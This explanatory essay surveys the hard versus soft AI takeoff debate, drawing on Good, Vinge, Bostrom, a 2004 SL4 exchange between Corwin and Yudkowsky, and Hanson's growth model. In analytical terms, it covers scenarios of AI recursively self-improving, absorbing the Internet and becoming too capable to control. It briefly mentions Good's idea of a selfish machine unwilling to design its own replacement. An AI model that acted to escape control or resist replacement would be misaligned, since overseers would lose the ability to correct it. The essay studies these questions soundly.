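# Hard and soft takeoff: would human-level AI quickly become superintelligence, and would cheap AI or self-improving AI come first?

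## What hard and soft takeoff mean

A takeoff is the transition from human-level artificial intelligence (AI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. A takeoff is hard if it happens too fast for society to respond while it is under way, which usually means minutes to months. It is soft if it takes years or decades and visibly affects the economy along the way. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how fast it will be and about whether AI cheap enough to take ordinary jobs will come before AI that can do the research needed to improve AI.

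### Good's argument

The idea behind the whole debate comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Such a machine would also surpass people at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He ran the steps together in a few lines. Taken one at a time, they are:

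1. People will build a machine that surpasses them in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing intelligent machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will do it better than people do.
3. A machine that designs better than people can produce a machine more intelligent than itself, and its successors can do the same.
4. Nothing halts the sequence before it has gone far beyond human intelligence.

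Few people dispute that design is an intellectual activity, but the claim that a machine can design something better than itself needs more support. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for it in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people designed a machine that is a better designer than they are. It can then make something better than the best thing people can make, and since people made the machine, it can make something better than itself. This argument treats intelligence as a quantity that can be compared across very different systems, an assumption Chalmers acknowledged making for simplicity.

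It also does not specify how large each gain is. Chalmers considered a case in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These machines keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described two other ways the process could stall. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not, or a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. To get around selfishness, he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

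Good's four steps contain no durations, so someone can accept all four and still expect a soft takeoff. When Chalmers restated the steps, he wrote that human-level AI will come "before long", AI more intelligent than any person "soon after", and superintelligence soon after that. He defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, but added that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

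A hard takeoff needs a further claim about pace, such as what Chalmers called the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level if there were no physical limits. A speed explosion is logically separate from an intelligence explosion, since a machine can become faster without becoming more intelligent. The doubling times also keep halving only if everything that goes into a new processor, including manufacturing and testing, speeds up along with the designers.

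### Vinge's classification and More's doubt

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and made the creation of superhuman intelligence the essence of what he called the Singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* recounts how the economist Robin Hanson later sought a proper examination of the idea by inviting 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge responded. An open debate followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

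"Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" appear in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) divided the future into three classes for planning purposes: the singularity does not happen or nobody can recognise it, there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff. He gave no durations, and he was not thinking only of AI. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI. He thought intelligence amplification, meaning technology that makes people themselves more intelligent, might develop slowly and then turn explosive. His Metaman scenario, in which humanity and its machines gradually merge into one large organism, would probably have a very gentle takeoff. His first bet would have been a very hard takeoff through finely distributed computer systems, and his second would have been no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage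 the complexity of software.

In notes for a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge later described a soft takeoff as one that takes years and whose exact beginning and end might be debatable. In an interview with Think:Act Magazine, *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he said a hard takeoff would take a few months or even a few hours, too fast for any human planning, while a soft one would take years or decades, leaving more time to plan.

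He took the hard case seriously because of analogies. In another essay, quoted by Gizmodo, he cited the rapid spread of malicious software and the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. These examples make fast change easier to imagine, but they are only loosely relevant to a takeoff. A computer worm, for instance, spreads by copying itself without improving.

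Max More, a philosopher and one of the thirteen commentators, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned the common assumption that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. Faster hardware would let a machine think like a person at high speed, but the machine would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower minds. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

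People can copy a program but not a good scientist, which weakens the comparison with human scientists. In part, More anticipated this objection when he granted that millions of fast machines working together would bring impressively rapid improvements, though no radical break. His point about waiting is harder to answer. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person's must still wait six months for the result of a six-month experiment, unless it can find a way to do without the experiment.

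More also doubted that superintelligence would change the world quickly once it existed. He argued that it would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of firms and institutions that move at their own speed, so even a sudden leap in ability would have gradual effects. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This doubt is separate from his doubt about how fast a machine's abilities would grow, since a hard takeoff in a laboratory could in principle be followed by slow change in the economy.

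### Bostrom's durations and his ratio

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three cases, which divide the timescale differently from Vinge's two. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets them out. LessWrong, a site where people have long discussed the subject, keeps the two-way split.

| Source | Fast or hard | Moderate | Slow or soft |
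|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, in Think:Act Magazine | a few hours to a few months | no such class | years or decades |
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 6* | minutes to days | months or years | decades or centuries |
| LessWrong | minutes, days or months | no such class | years or decades |

A five-year takeoff is thus soft by Vinge's definition but moderate by Bostrom's, so two people can make the same forecast and call it by different names.

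Bostrom also proposed a way to think about the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from human researchers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so higher recalcitrance means less improvement from the same effort. The equation is true by definition, so forecasting with it requires assumptions about how the two quantities behave. If both stay constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the system supplies all the effort, and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth, with intelligence doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, the doublings come closer together. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again. Much of the disagreement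 over takeoff speed is about whether recalcitrance would rise faster than the system's ability to improve itself.

Bostrom thought that optimisation power would rise first as human-level AI attracted money and attention, and again once the system passed what he called the crossover, the point beyond which its own work drives most of its improvement. He expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall, partly because a project could buy much more hardware and partly because a machine able to read could quickly absorb what people have written. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

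*Superintelligence 6* raises objections to both parts of this. If extra hardware and a library of human text are such easy ways to improve an AI, developers will probably have used them already on the way to human level. This objection has held up well for text, since developers trained language models on much of the public web while those models still fell far short of people. The crossover may also be a long way off. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend about half a per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, a real feedback effect but far too small to notice. A project has to produce most of its own inputs before self-improvement takes over, and reaching human level does not guarantee that.

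### Arrival, duration and smoothness

People arguing about takeoff often confuse three questions: when human-level AI will arrive, how long the takeoff will last after that, and whether progress will be smooth or come in jumps. The answer to each can vary without the others, so human-level AI could arrive late and still be followed by a short takeoff. Good guessed in 1962 that his machine would exist by 1978, while Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Chalmers still found it reasonable that the next steps might take only years.

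A takeoff's smoothness is also independent of its length. An ability that doubles every hour follows a smooth curve and grows about a thousandfold in ten hours, which is a hard takeoff by any of the definitions above. A few sudden breakthroughs a decade apart would make a jerky but soft takeoff. Writers disagree about what to measure, too. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy rather than by the abilities of a machine.

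Measuring the length of a takeoff also requires a starting point, and "human-level" is a poor one. Chalmers counts an AI as human-level when it is at least as intelligent as an average person, while Good's machine has to beat the cleverest person at everything. Even a machine that improved evenly across all fields would match the average person some time before it beat the cleverest. Real machines improve unevenly, so one may be far above the average person in some fields and far below in others, with no single level to compare. Good foresaw machines with a little intelligence and an immense memory, which would transform scientific research while their music and poetry remained uninspired.

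How fast a takeoff looks depends partly on when a machine counts as human-level. Suppose human intellectual work consists of ten abilities, and a machine overtakes people at the first in year 0, at nine of them by year 15, and at the tenth in year 20. The transition takes twenty years if the clock starts at the first ability, but the takeoff looks very short if the clock starts at the tenth, because by then the machine has been superhuman at most of the others for years. The abilities that matter for AI research may also come early. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion observed that a program good only at improving algorithms could be run on its own source code, without any of the general competence that "human-level" suggests.

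### The order of the steps

So it is more useful to ask in what order three events happen. Specialised superiority is AI beating people in some fields while falling short in others. Cost parity is the point at which AI does a task for no more than a person charges. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Specialised superiority is the natural first step. People disagree about whether cost parity or recursive self-improvement comes next, as participants in a 2004 mailing-list exchange did.

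In Good's early writing, self-improving AI comes before cheap AI. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine can design a better one, an "explosion" will occur and people will no longer need to work. In his more detailed 1962 essay, people build a first machine at great expense, teach it how it works, and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". Unemployment comes afterwards, from simple robots that the main machines have designed. In this account, the explosion makes AI cheap, and nobody loses a job to AI before it starts.

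Self-improving AI might come before cheap AI because it could be worth using while it is still expensive. A machine that costs a thousand dollars an hour to run will not replace a clerk, but an AI developer might pay that much if the machine did the work of a first-rate researcher. Cheap AI might come first because research draws on many abilities at once. A machine that lacks some of them may already be able to do simpler jobs, and its price could fall while developers work on the rest.

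Which comes first determines how much warning people get. If cost parity comes first, employers, workers and governments see machines taking over paid work while AI progress still depends on human researchers. They can change laws and learn from experience which changes work. If self-improvement comes first, the main evidence is inside a few laboratories, and the public may not meet cheap and capable AI until it is already far beyond human level. Any response then has to happen during the takeoff. That may be enough in a soft takeoff, but it would not be in a hard one because, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, human institutions work on much longer timescales and would have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

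A long period of cheap AI would thus give people time to prepare even for a takeoff that lasted only weeks, though they might not use it that way. They could tell from falling wages that machines had become cheap and capable, but not how close those machines were to doing AI research, and a government could easily treat the whole matter as an unemployment problem.

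## The 2004 mailing-list exchange on the order of the steps

In 2004, people who expected a takeoff were discussing its stages on several email lists. SL4 mainly covered AI and the singularity, extropy-chat continued the Extropians list, and wta-talk belonged to the World Transhumanist Association. On 29 December, an argument began on SL4 about what would come first. Justin Corwin, who worked for the AI company A2I2, had posted an essay on how AI might make money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that AI might start improving itself before it could make money.

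### The staged argument

Corwin's essay contains part of a broader argument that cheap AI will come before self-improving AI. The full sequence is:

1. AI reaches specialised superiority.
2. The first such systems are expensive, so people use them only where their advantage is greatest.
3. The price falls to cost parity for many ordinary jobs, and workers lose those jobs.
4. Recursive self-improvement begins only later, and the takeoff with it.

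This list combines points from several texts people were reading and writing in 2004, so it has no single author. Corwin expected early AI to yield only limited products. On extropy-chat, Clemmensen (2004), in *Re: A slow down in Moore's law?*, pointed out that Moore's law was originally about cost per transistor, which was still falling, not processor speed. The programmer Hal Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, forwarded an essay from wta-talk in which Hanson expected wages to fall quickly along with the price of machines. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had already described the expensive beginning, when computers do only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage over people.

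The first three premises do not imply the fourth. They could be true of almost any machine, including ones that will never improve themselves. The fourth needs a separate reason, such as that AI research is harder than most paid work, so machines will become able to do it later. Without such a reason, somebody can accept that AI will start out specialised and expensive and eventually take jobs, but still expect it to begin improving itself while it is expensive.

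Premise 3 also combines two events that could be years apart, because employers may be slow to use a machine after it becomes cheap enough. Hanson had written elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer. When Finney forwarded the essay, he asked how that fitted with the prediction that some computer technology would soon make the economy grow much faster. His question was about growth, but slow absorption is also a problem for the staged order. If employers need ten years to reorganise work around cheap AI, self-improvement has ten more years to arrive before most of the jobs go.

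### Corwin's plateaus

Corwin wanted to be able to tell investors what AI was good for. In Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes him at length, he calls a cautious estimate of its value nearly impossible because it takes three things for granted:

- AI affects the economy before it changes everything else. Corwin thought this quite possible, and he was willing to count even runaway inflation in the last week, as everyone with money tried to avert the apocalypse.
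- AI development is stable for long enough that people can put a value on its products.
- The developers keep control of what they have built and can profit from it. Governments might not allow that, several projects might succeed at once, and thieves might copy the software.

The second assumption matters most for the order of the steps. Corwin did not think that AI would naturally stop at human intelligence. Each design probably has a ceiling, he wrote, but an AI will not have the same design as a person, so it is just as likely to stop at the level of a mouse or a dolphin, or so far above people that nobody can measure it. He thought a shortage of computing power might hold AI back for a time. He expected the shortage to end soon, as computers overtook the brain, but thought the delay would still last enough years to matter economically.

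He forecast a series of plateaus that would come faster and faster, starting from the low animal intelligence that researchers were then trying to build. Progress would be slow at first and the products limited. Later, the main difficulty would be training AIs and transferring what one had learned to another, and this would be the best time to make money. In industry, people would then make the hardest decisions, and ordinary programs would handle those that programmers could reduce to fixed rules. AI would make the decisions in between, which are too general or too expensive to program but not complex enough to need a person.

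Corwin expected the middle group to grow by taking work from ordinary programs, as it became cheaper to "throw AI at the problem" than to write a program for it, and from people, as AI became able to make harder decisions. An insurance company, for example, might first use AI to sort letters too varied for a fixed set of rules, and later to settle claims that had needed an experienced clerk. Corwin did not, however, predict mass unemployment.

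He admitted that he had no real evidence of how long this period would last, since it would depend on how hard it was to make AI more intelligent. He suspected that early designs would be inefficient and badly suited to further improvement, so researchers might need an entirely new theory to reach higher levels of intelligence. He saw no reason why finding one should take longer than finding the first had, unless it was beyond human ability. At some point after that, the arrival of another kind of intelligence would make economic ambitions irrelevant.

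Corwin therefore argues only for a period in which AI makes money, and the staged argument needs more than that. A company could profit for ten years from an expensive product that does a small part of a clerk's work, without AI ever reaching cost parity for most jobs. If self-improvement began then, Corwin would have been right about the profits, but mass job loss would still not have come first.

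### Yudkowsky's three triggers

For Yudkowsky, the essay's main mistake was to leave out recursive self-improvement. If AI improves only as fast as people build better computers, he wrote, there can be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". He gave three ways in which that decade might fail to happen or be cut short. Each of them ends in what he called FOOM, a sudden runaway increase in ability:

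1. The AI reaches a threshold, still below human level, at which improving itself becomes feasible, and it takes off immediately.
2. The AI reaches a threshold and then absorbs the Internet.
3. The AI reaches a threshold and earns a billion dollars, and the company's directors spend the money on a new supercomputer for it.

Members of these lists had a very short takeoff in mind. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, quoted a message from a participant calling himself spike66, who described the hardest takeoff he knew of, in which an AI writes all the software it needs in the last few minutes before the singularity, without human guidance. In his reply to Corwin, Yudkowsky did not say how long the FOOM would last, but he insisted that a frantic final week is very different from the five or twenty years of gradual economic development that people like to imagine.

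The order of the steps depends heavily on whether the threshold for self-improvement is below human level. An AI that needed every human ability before it could improve itself would be able to do ordinary jobs by then, and only its price would keep it out of them. If it needed only some of those abilities, it could take off while it was still useless as a clerk or a nurse. Yudkowsky wrote the passage as a series of ifs and gave no argument in this message that the threshold is that low. The passage is a good objection to an essay that never considered the possibility, but it gives much less support to his description of gradual progress as "a nice fantasy".

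The second trigger is open to the objection in *Superintelligence 6* that developers will already have used such an easy source of improvement, as they later did with the public web. This does not strictly refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about an AI that had already reached the threshold, but it makes it less likely that an AI will get there before reading any of the Internet.

The third trigger is odd because it makes commercial success a cause of takeoff. Most of what Corwin wanted would still happen, since the AI would have to be on sale for some time before takeoff to earn a billion dollars. But rising profits, which investors would normally take as a sign that a business was settling down, would bring takeoff closer by letting the company afford the supercomputer sooner.

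In April, J. Andrew Rogers had given a reason to think that a company could not keep the interval going by declining to buy the supercomputer (*Re: AI timeframes*, 2004). Rogers argued that an AI, like money, has no value unless somebody uses it, and that a stronger AI is worth more. An AI is also cheap to build and fairly easy to steal. A competitor with more money can pay for a stronger version and destroy the first company's advantage, so each company has to improve its AI as fast as possible, until the AI becomes too capable to control. Rogers expected much the same outcome if a company worked slowly and in secret, because others would build their own systems and overtake it.

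His argument depends on his assumption that the AI business is cheap to enter. If a competitive system needs an enormous computer, few companies can join the race, and a newcomer is less likely to overtake everyone. Those few may still fear each other, though, and each will be rich enough to buy the next computer. Whether entry is cheap or expensive, high profits alone give no one a reason to stop at the profitable stage.

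Yudkowsky himself had once thought of commerce as part of the route. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he proposed starting an AI industry, though he later added a note that this might be unnecessary. By 2004 he worried that researchers trying to please investors, who ask whether AI can make money, would gradually come to treat that as the main question. He thought the main question was whether anyone would build a safe AI before someone else built an unsafe self-improving one.

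He also accused AI researchers of counting the same doubt repeatedly. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a coin is weighted to come up heads nine times in ten. If the coin is weighted, the chance of three heads in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Multiplying that by 80 per cent once gives 58 per cent, plus a little for the chance that the coin is fair. Someone who multiplies by 80 per cent for each toss gets only 37 per cent.

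Yudkowsky thought people did this with AI. In his view, they felt they had been daring enough once they said human-level AI was possible, and would not go on to consider self-improvement. The warning is fair, but it establishes only that forecasters should count the doubt about human-level AI once. They still have to estimate how likely early self-improvement is if human-level AI does come, and the coin example doesn't help them do that.

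Another of Yudkowsky's rules is also a problem for his own side. When Corwin wrote that a few people without money would not be able to solve AI, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. By the same rule, nobody in 2004 could say that self-improvement would be feasible below human level. Years earlier, Hanson had asked him what his estimates of very fast growth were based on, if not on comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, answered in effect that he had designed the system and was explaining how he thought it would work. A design can be a good basis for a forecast only once someone has built enough of it to check.

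### Ability against hardware and ability against time

Yudkowsky objected that Corwin had treated plateaus as features of a graph of ability against time. Yudkowsky's own paper on the structure of minds, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also described plateaus and breakthroughs, but on a graph of ability against efficiency, hardware and knowledge.

To get from one graph to the other, one has to know how quickly the efficiency, hardware and knowledge increase. Call the three together the AI's resources, R, and its ability A. The first graph shows how ability depends on resources:

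A = f(R)

If people provide all the resources at their own steady pace, the graph against time has much the same shape as the graph against resources. Each plateau lasts for as long as people need to gather what the next breakthrough requires. If the AI helps to provide the resources, the pace depends on its ability as well:

rate of increase in R = human contribution + AI's contribution, which depends on A

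Ability now depends on resources, and the growth of resources depends on ability. This is what Yudkowsky meant by folding the graph "in on itself". His three triggers correspond to the three kinds of resource. An AI that rewrites itself becomes more efficient, one that absorbs the Internet gains knowledge, and one whose owners buy it a supercomputer gains hardware.

Suppose, for example, that an AI has reached a plateau, and its resources must double three times before its ability rises again. If people double the resources every two years, the plateau lasts six years. If the AI's own research makes the doubling four times as fast, the plateau lasts eighteen months. A company that had planned on six years of steady sales would be badly wrong, even if its graph of ability against hardware was exactly right.

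But the plateaus remain even with this feedback. An AI's ability does not rise during a plateau, so neither does its contribution. It shortens the wait by a fixed factor that depends on how good it already is at research. An AI stuck at the level of a dolphin would contribute nothing, so its plateau would last the full six years. Even on Yudkowsky's own graph, the low animal plateaus that Corwin expected to come first could easily take as long as Corwin thought. The disagreement is about the later plateaus, where an AI might be good at programming but still unable to do most jobs.

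### What would settle the order

For there to be some profitable interval, someone only has to be able to sell an AI before any AI can improve itself. To rule this out, AI would have to become capable of improving itself before it was worth paying for, and takeoff would have to be too fast for anyone to sell anything along the way. Those conditions are hard to meet together, since even a narrow and unreliable system can be worth money to somebody.

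A long period of cheap AI is much harder to guarantee, though a shortage of hardware might do it. Hanson (2000), in *Re: AI: Rodney A. Brooks online papers*, saw a real possibility that hardware was the main limit on AI research. If so, he suggested, the best plan would be to do little research for now, invest the money, and spend more once computers were good enough. Clever researchers could not get far ahead of the hardware, and presumably neither could clever AIs. Progress would then depend on the computers people built, and Yudkowsky was prepared to accept a decade of profits under that condition. A rich developer could still get ahead by buying a great many computers at once, so a hardware shortage would guarantee a long period of cheap AI only if no developer could afford enough of them.

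A later LessWrong essay, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, considers a more permanent shortage of computing power. Physical limits might prevent even a very advanced intelligence from improving much on existing hardware designs. Computing power per dollar would then stop rising, and a self-improving AI might be unaffordable for generations. The essay also considers a possible limit on how efficiently software can use a given number of operations. Neither limit is enough by itself to put cheap AI first. If an AI clerk needed as much computing power as an AI researcher, a permanent shortage would keep both out of reach. For cheap AI to come first, clerks would have to need much less computing power than researchers.

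Depending on the order in which an AI acquires its skills, it could also take over jobs before it starts improving itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay *Hard Takeoff* suggested that people might have years or decades of warning if a takeoff has to wait until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook. Self-improvement will also start more gently if developers add and improve the AI's skills one by one. That seems plausible for an AI that learns the work of clerks and drivers along the way. It is less reassuring if programming is among the early skills, because an AI can program well without being able to do anything most people would notice.

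Finney also had an independent argument that the public would get early warning. In a message that Molloy (2000) quoted in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Finney predicted that businesses would put each improvement in AI to work immediately because there was so much money to make. The public would therefore know the state of the art, and would argue about the ethical and practical problems of intelligent machines long before any AI became superhuman. He was probably right that businesses would be eager to sell AI, but he assumed that the AI on sale would be about as good as the best in existence. A developer might earn more by keeping its best system for its own research, and then the public would be arguing about an older one.

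### Eder's economic crossover

Dani Eder had tried to date the singularity from costs alone in January 2003. His estimate appears in a reply from Michael LaTorra, who posted to SL4 as mike99 (2003), in *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI*. (The abbreviation stands for "the end of the world as we know it".) Eder looked for an "economic crossover" at which computing power would become cheaper than brain power for general design work. He measured computing power in teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second, and reasoned as follows:

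1. A human brain is equivalent to somewhere between 100 and 100,000 teraflops.
2. A computer that works day and night at the rate of one design engineer is worth about $3 million.
3. The crossover therefore comes when a teraflop costs $30,000 if the low figure for the brain is right, or $30 if the high one is.
4. Computers will reach those prices in 5 to 20 years, which means between 2008 and 2023.
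5. People will need about seven more years to put the computers to good use, so the singularity will come between 2015 and 2030.

The dates depend heavily on the first step. The high estimate for the brain is a thousand times the low one, and the price of computing has to halve about ten times to fall by that factor. Eder allowed fifteen years for this, which assumes that the price halves about every eighteen months. Each further doubling of the estimate would delay the singularity by another year and a half. LaTorra thought the approach reasonable but the numbers too uncertain to help much with the date. He also suspected that the new machines might become useful sooner than personal computers had.

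A more serious gap in Eder's arithmetic is that it leaves out software. He calculates when a computer as powerful as a brain becomes cheap enough, and assumes that somebody will know by then how to make it do an engineer's work. The early end of his range, 2015, passed without a singularity, but this is only weak evidence against his method because the range is so wide that it has not ended yet.

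His estimate also makes it harder to say whether cheap AI or self-improving AI would come first, because the job that becomes cheap in his account is design, and designing better machines is how a takeoff is supposed to start. Cheap design would then put the engineer out of work and begin self-improvement at about the same time. The seven-year delay might be shorter for self-improvement, however, because an AI developer could set the first affordable machines to work on their successors straight away, while a manufacturer would have to reorganise its whole design department.

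LaTorra gave an example of what specialised machines could already do. John Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter had used genetic programming, which imitates evolution by mutating and recombining programs and keeping the best, on a supercomputer with 1,000 Pentium chips. In electronics, it had reproduced 15 previously patented inventions, six of them dating from after January 2000. It had also produced a controller that the three considered better than those in common industrial use. This fits the beginning of the staged argument well, because the system did expert work in a narrow field and needed a thousand processors to do it. But the circuits and controllers it designed did not improve its own ability to design.

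### An example with invented prices

Eder looked for a single price at which machines replace people, but the same AI may be worth more in one job than in another. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of AI labour costs $5,000 today and the price halves every year. The ordinary wage is $50 an hour, but an hour of AI research is worth $500 to a developer because the results improve every later system. Suppose also that the AI can already do both ordinary work and AI research, so only its price matters.

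The time a price takes to fall is the halving time multiplied by the number of halvings:

time = halving time × log₂(starting price ÷ final price)

A fall from $5,000 to $500 is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 halvings, so the AI is worth using for research after 3.3 years. To compete with an ordinary worker, it has to become ten times cheaper again, which brings it to $50 after 6.6 years. Self-improvement therefore begins 3.3 years before jobs are at risk.

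The 3.3-year estimate holds only if the AI's research does not affect the price. Suppose the AI finds more efficient ways to run AI, and the price starts halving every three months. The second tenfold fall then takes about ten months. The price of AI labour reaches the ordinary wage about 4.2 years from the start, and jobs are lost almost two and a half years earlier than under the original trend. A year later, an hour of AI labour costs about $3.

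The result changes with the assumptions:

| Invented case | AI research begins | AI reaches the ordinary wage |
|---|---|---|
| Research has no effect on the price | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Research cuts the halving time to six months | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| Research cuts the halving time to three months | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| AI cannot do research until year 8 | 8 years | 6.6 years |

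Only the last case follows the staged order, because the AI lacks an ability, regardless of what the AI costs. In the other three, research comes first because it pays better than ordinary work. So the fact that AI will be expensive at first is not enough to defend the staged argument.

The example leaves out the time employers need to change how they work. If they needed two years, the jobs in the three-month case would disappear after about 6.2 years, nearly three years after the AI had started doing research. The price would not have given much warning either, because anyone who followed it for the first three years would have seen it halve every year and expected to have until the middle of year 7.

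## Hanson's growth model, from expensive machines to falling wages

In 1998, Hanson wrote *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses standard growth theory to work out what would happen if computers slowly became cheap and capable enough to do most human jobs. His model covers the part of the staged argument that runs from expensive machines to lost jobs. In the invented example above, an expensive AI goes into research first because research pays best, but research has no special place in Hanson's model, which ends in very fast growth without any recursive self-improvement.

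### Complements and substitutes

A machine complements workers when it raises the value of their work, and substitutes for them when it does the work instead. The same machine can complement some workers and substitute for others. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later popular account of his theory, Hanson gave the example of the mass-produced car, which in the 1920s was assembled mostly by machines. This raised the pay of machinists and car designers, because more money depended on a good design, but it lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands.

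Machines had mostly raised the demand for skilled workers, and economists generally expected this to continue. A few, including Keynes and Leontief, forecast that machines would eventually replace most workers. Hanson wanted a single model in which both views could be right at different times. He treated different jobs as complements, and a person and a machine as substitutes within any one job. If a computer takes over a firm's accounts and does them well, the sales staff's work becomes more valuable, but the accountant needs another job.

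### The simplest version

Hanson began with a common equation for the output of an economy:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

- Y is total output per year.
- A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour.
- M is ordinary computers, which help workers but cannot replace them.
- K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and people's education.
- α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. If labour grows by 1 per cent, for instance, output grows by about α per cent.

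Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them, so L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour. Hanson assumed that α, β and γ add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He chose this and other assumptions to keep his growth estimates low.

In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output, which is α × Y ÷ L. The owner of a machine worker also needs a certain return on it each year:

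rent = P × (I + d)

Here P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The rent has to cover interest on the purchase price and the machine's loss of value. If I and d stay constant, the rent falls as fast as the price.

At first the rent is higher than the wage, so nobody buys a machine to do a person's job. U is zero and the wage is α × Y ÷ H, which rises whenever output grows faster than the population. Cheaper ordinary computers raise output and therefore wages. Once the rent falls to the wage, investors start buying machine workers. If the wage were above the rent, they would buy more, and the extra labour would push the wage back down. From then on the wage equals the rent, so if computer prices halve every two years, wages do too.

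The same change makes the economy grow much faster. Hanson's equation for steady growth is, in slightly different notation:

growth of Y = (growth of A + h × growth of H + m × d) ÷ (1 − β − m)

The exponent h is for work that only people do, and m is for work that computers do. Hanson set β at 0.5, population growth at 1.5 per cent a year and the growth of general technology at 1 per cent. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so d is about 35 per cent. Before machines can replace people, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, and output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Afterwards, h is zero and m is 0.27, and output grows by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. The top of the fraction grows fivefold because the fast fall in computer prices now applies to all labour. The bottom halves because extra output can buy extra machine workers.

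These figures depend on people having no work left that only they can do. Hanson also considered a case where customers insist on being served by a human, so h falls only to 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months, and wages go back to rising with output.

### Ranking the jobs

In the simplest version, machines become able to do every human job at the same moment. Hanson then made the change gradual by ranking jobs from 0 to 1 according to how much better people are at them. He called a job's place in the ranking θ and the human advantage a(θ), so if a(θ) is 20, one person does as much of that job as 20 machines. The total work done in a job is

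f(θ) = a(θ) × h(θ) + m(θ)

where h(θ) and m(θ) are now the numbers of people and machines doing it. Output is then given by

ln Y = ln A + β ln K + ρ ∫ ln f(θ) dθ

The integral adds up all the jobs from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how strongly output responds to all of them together. Because the equation uses logarithms, the jobs' contributions multiply each other, which makes the jobs complements.

At any time there is one border job, b. Machines do everything below it and people do everything above it. Machines take the next job when hiring enough of them to match one person becomes cheaper than paying that person, so at the border

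wage = a(b) × rent

As machines get cheaper, the rent falls but the border moves up to jobs where people have a larger advantage. Wages rise if a(b) grows faster than the rent shrinks. If people's advantage rises steeply from one job to the next, machines take over only a few more jobs even when the rent falls a lot, and the remaining workers gain from cheap machine labour in the jobs machines do. If the next jobs are about equally hard for machines, a(b) hardly changes and wages fall almost as fast as computer prices.

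In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared this to the sea rising over a landscape. The tasks machines do best are already under water, and those people do best are on high ground. The shoreline moves slowly while the coast is steep, but once the water reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a huge number of jobs.

The change could be quick even if the plateau were not perfectly flat. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one-quarter of the way up. Hanson calculated that machines could then go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to doing 75 per cent in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year. Over those four years a(b) triples while the rent falls to a quarter, so the wage drops by about a quarter, even though output per person more than doubles.

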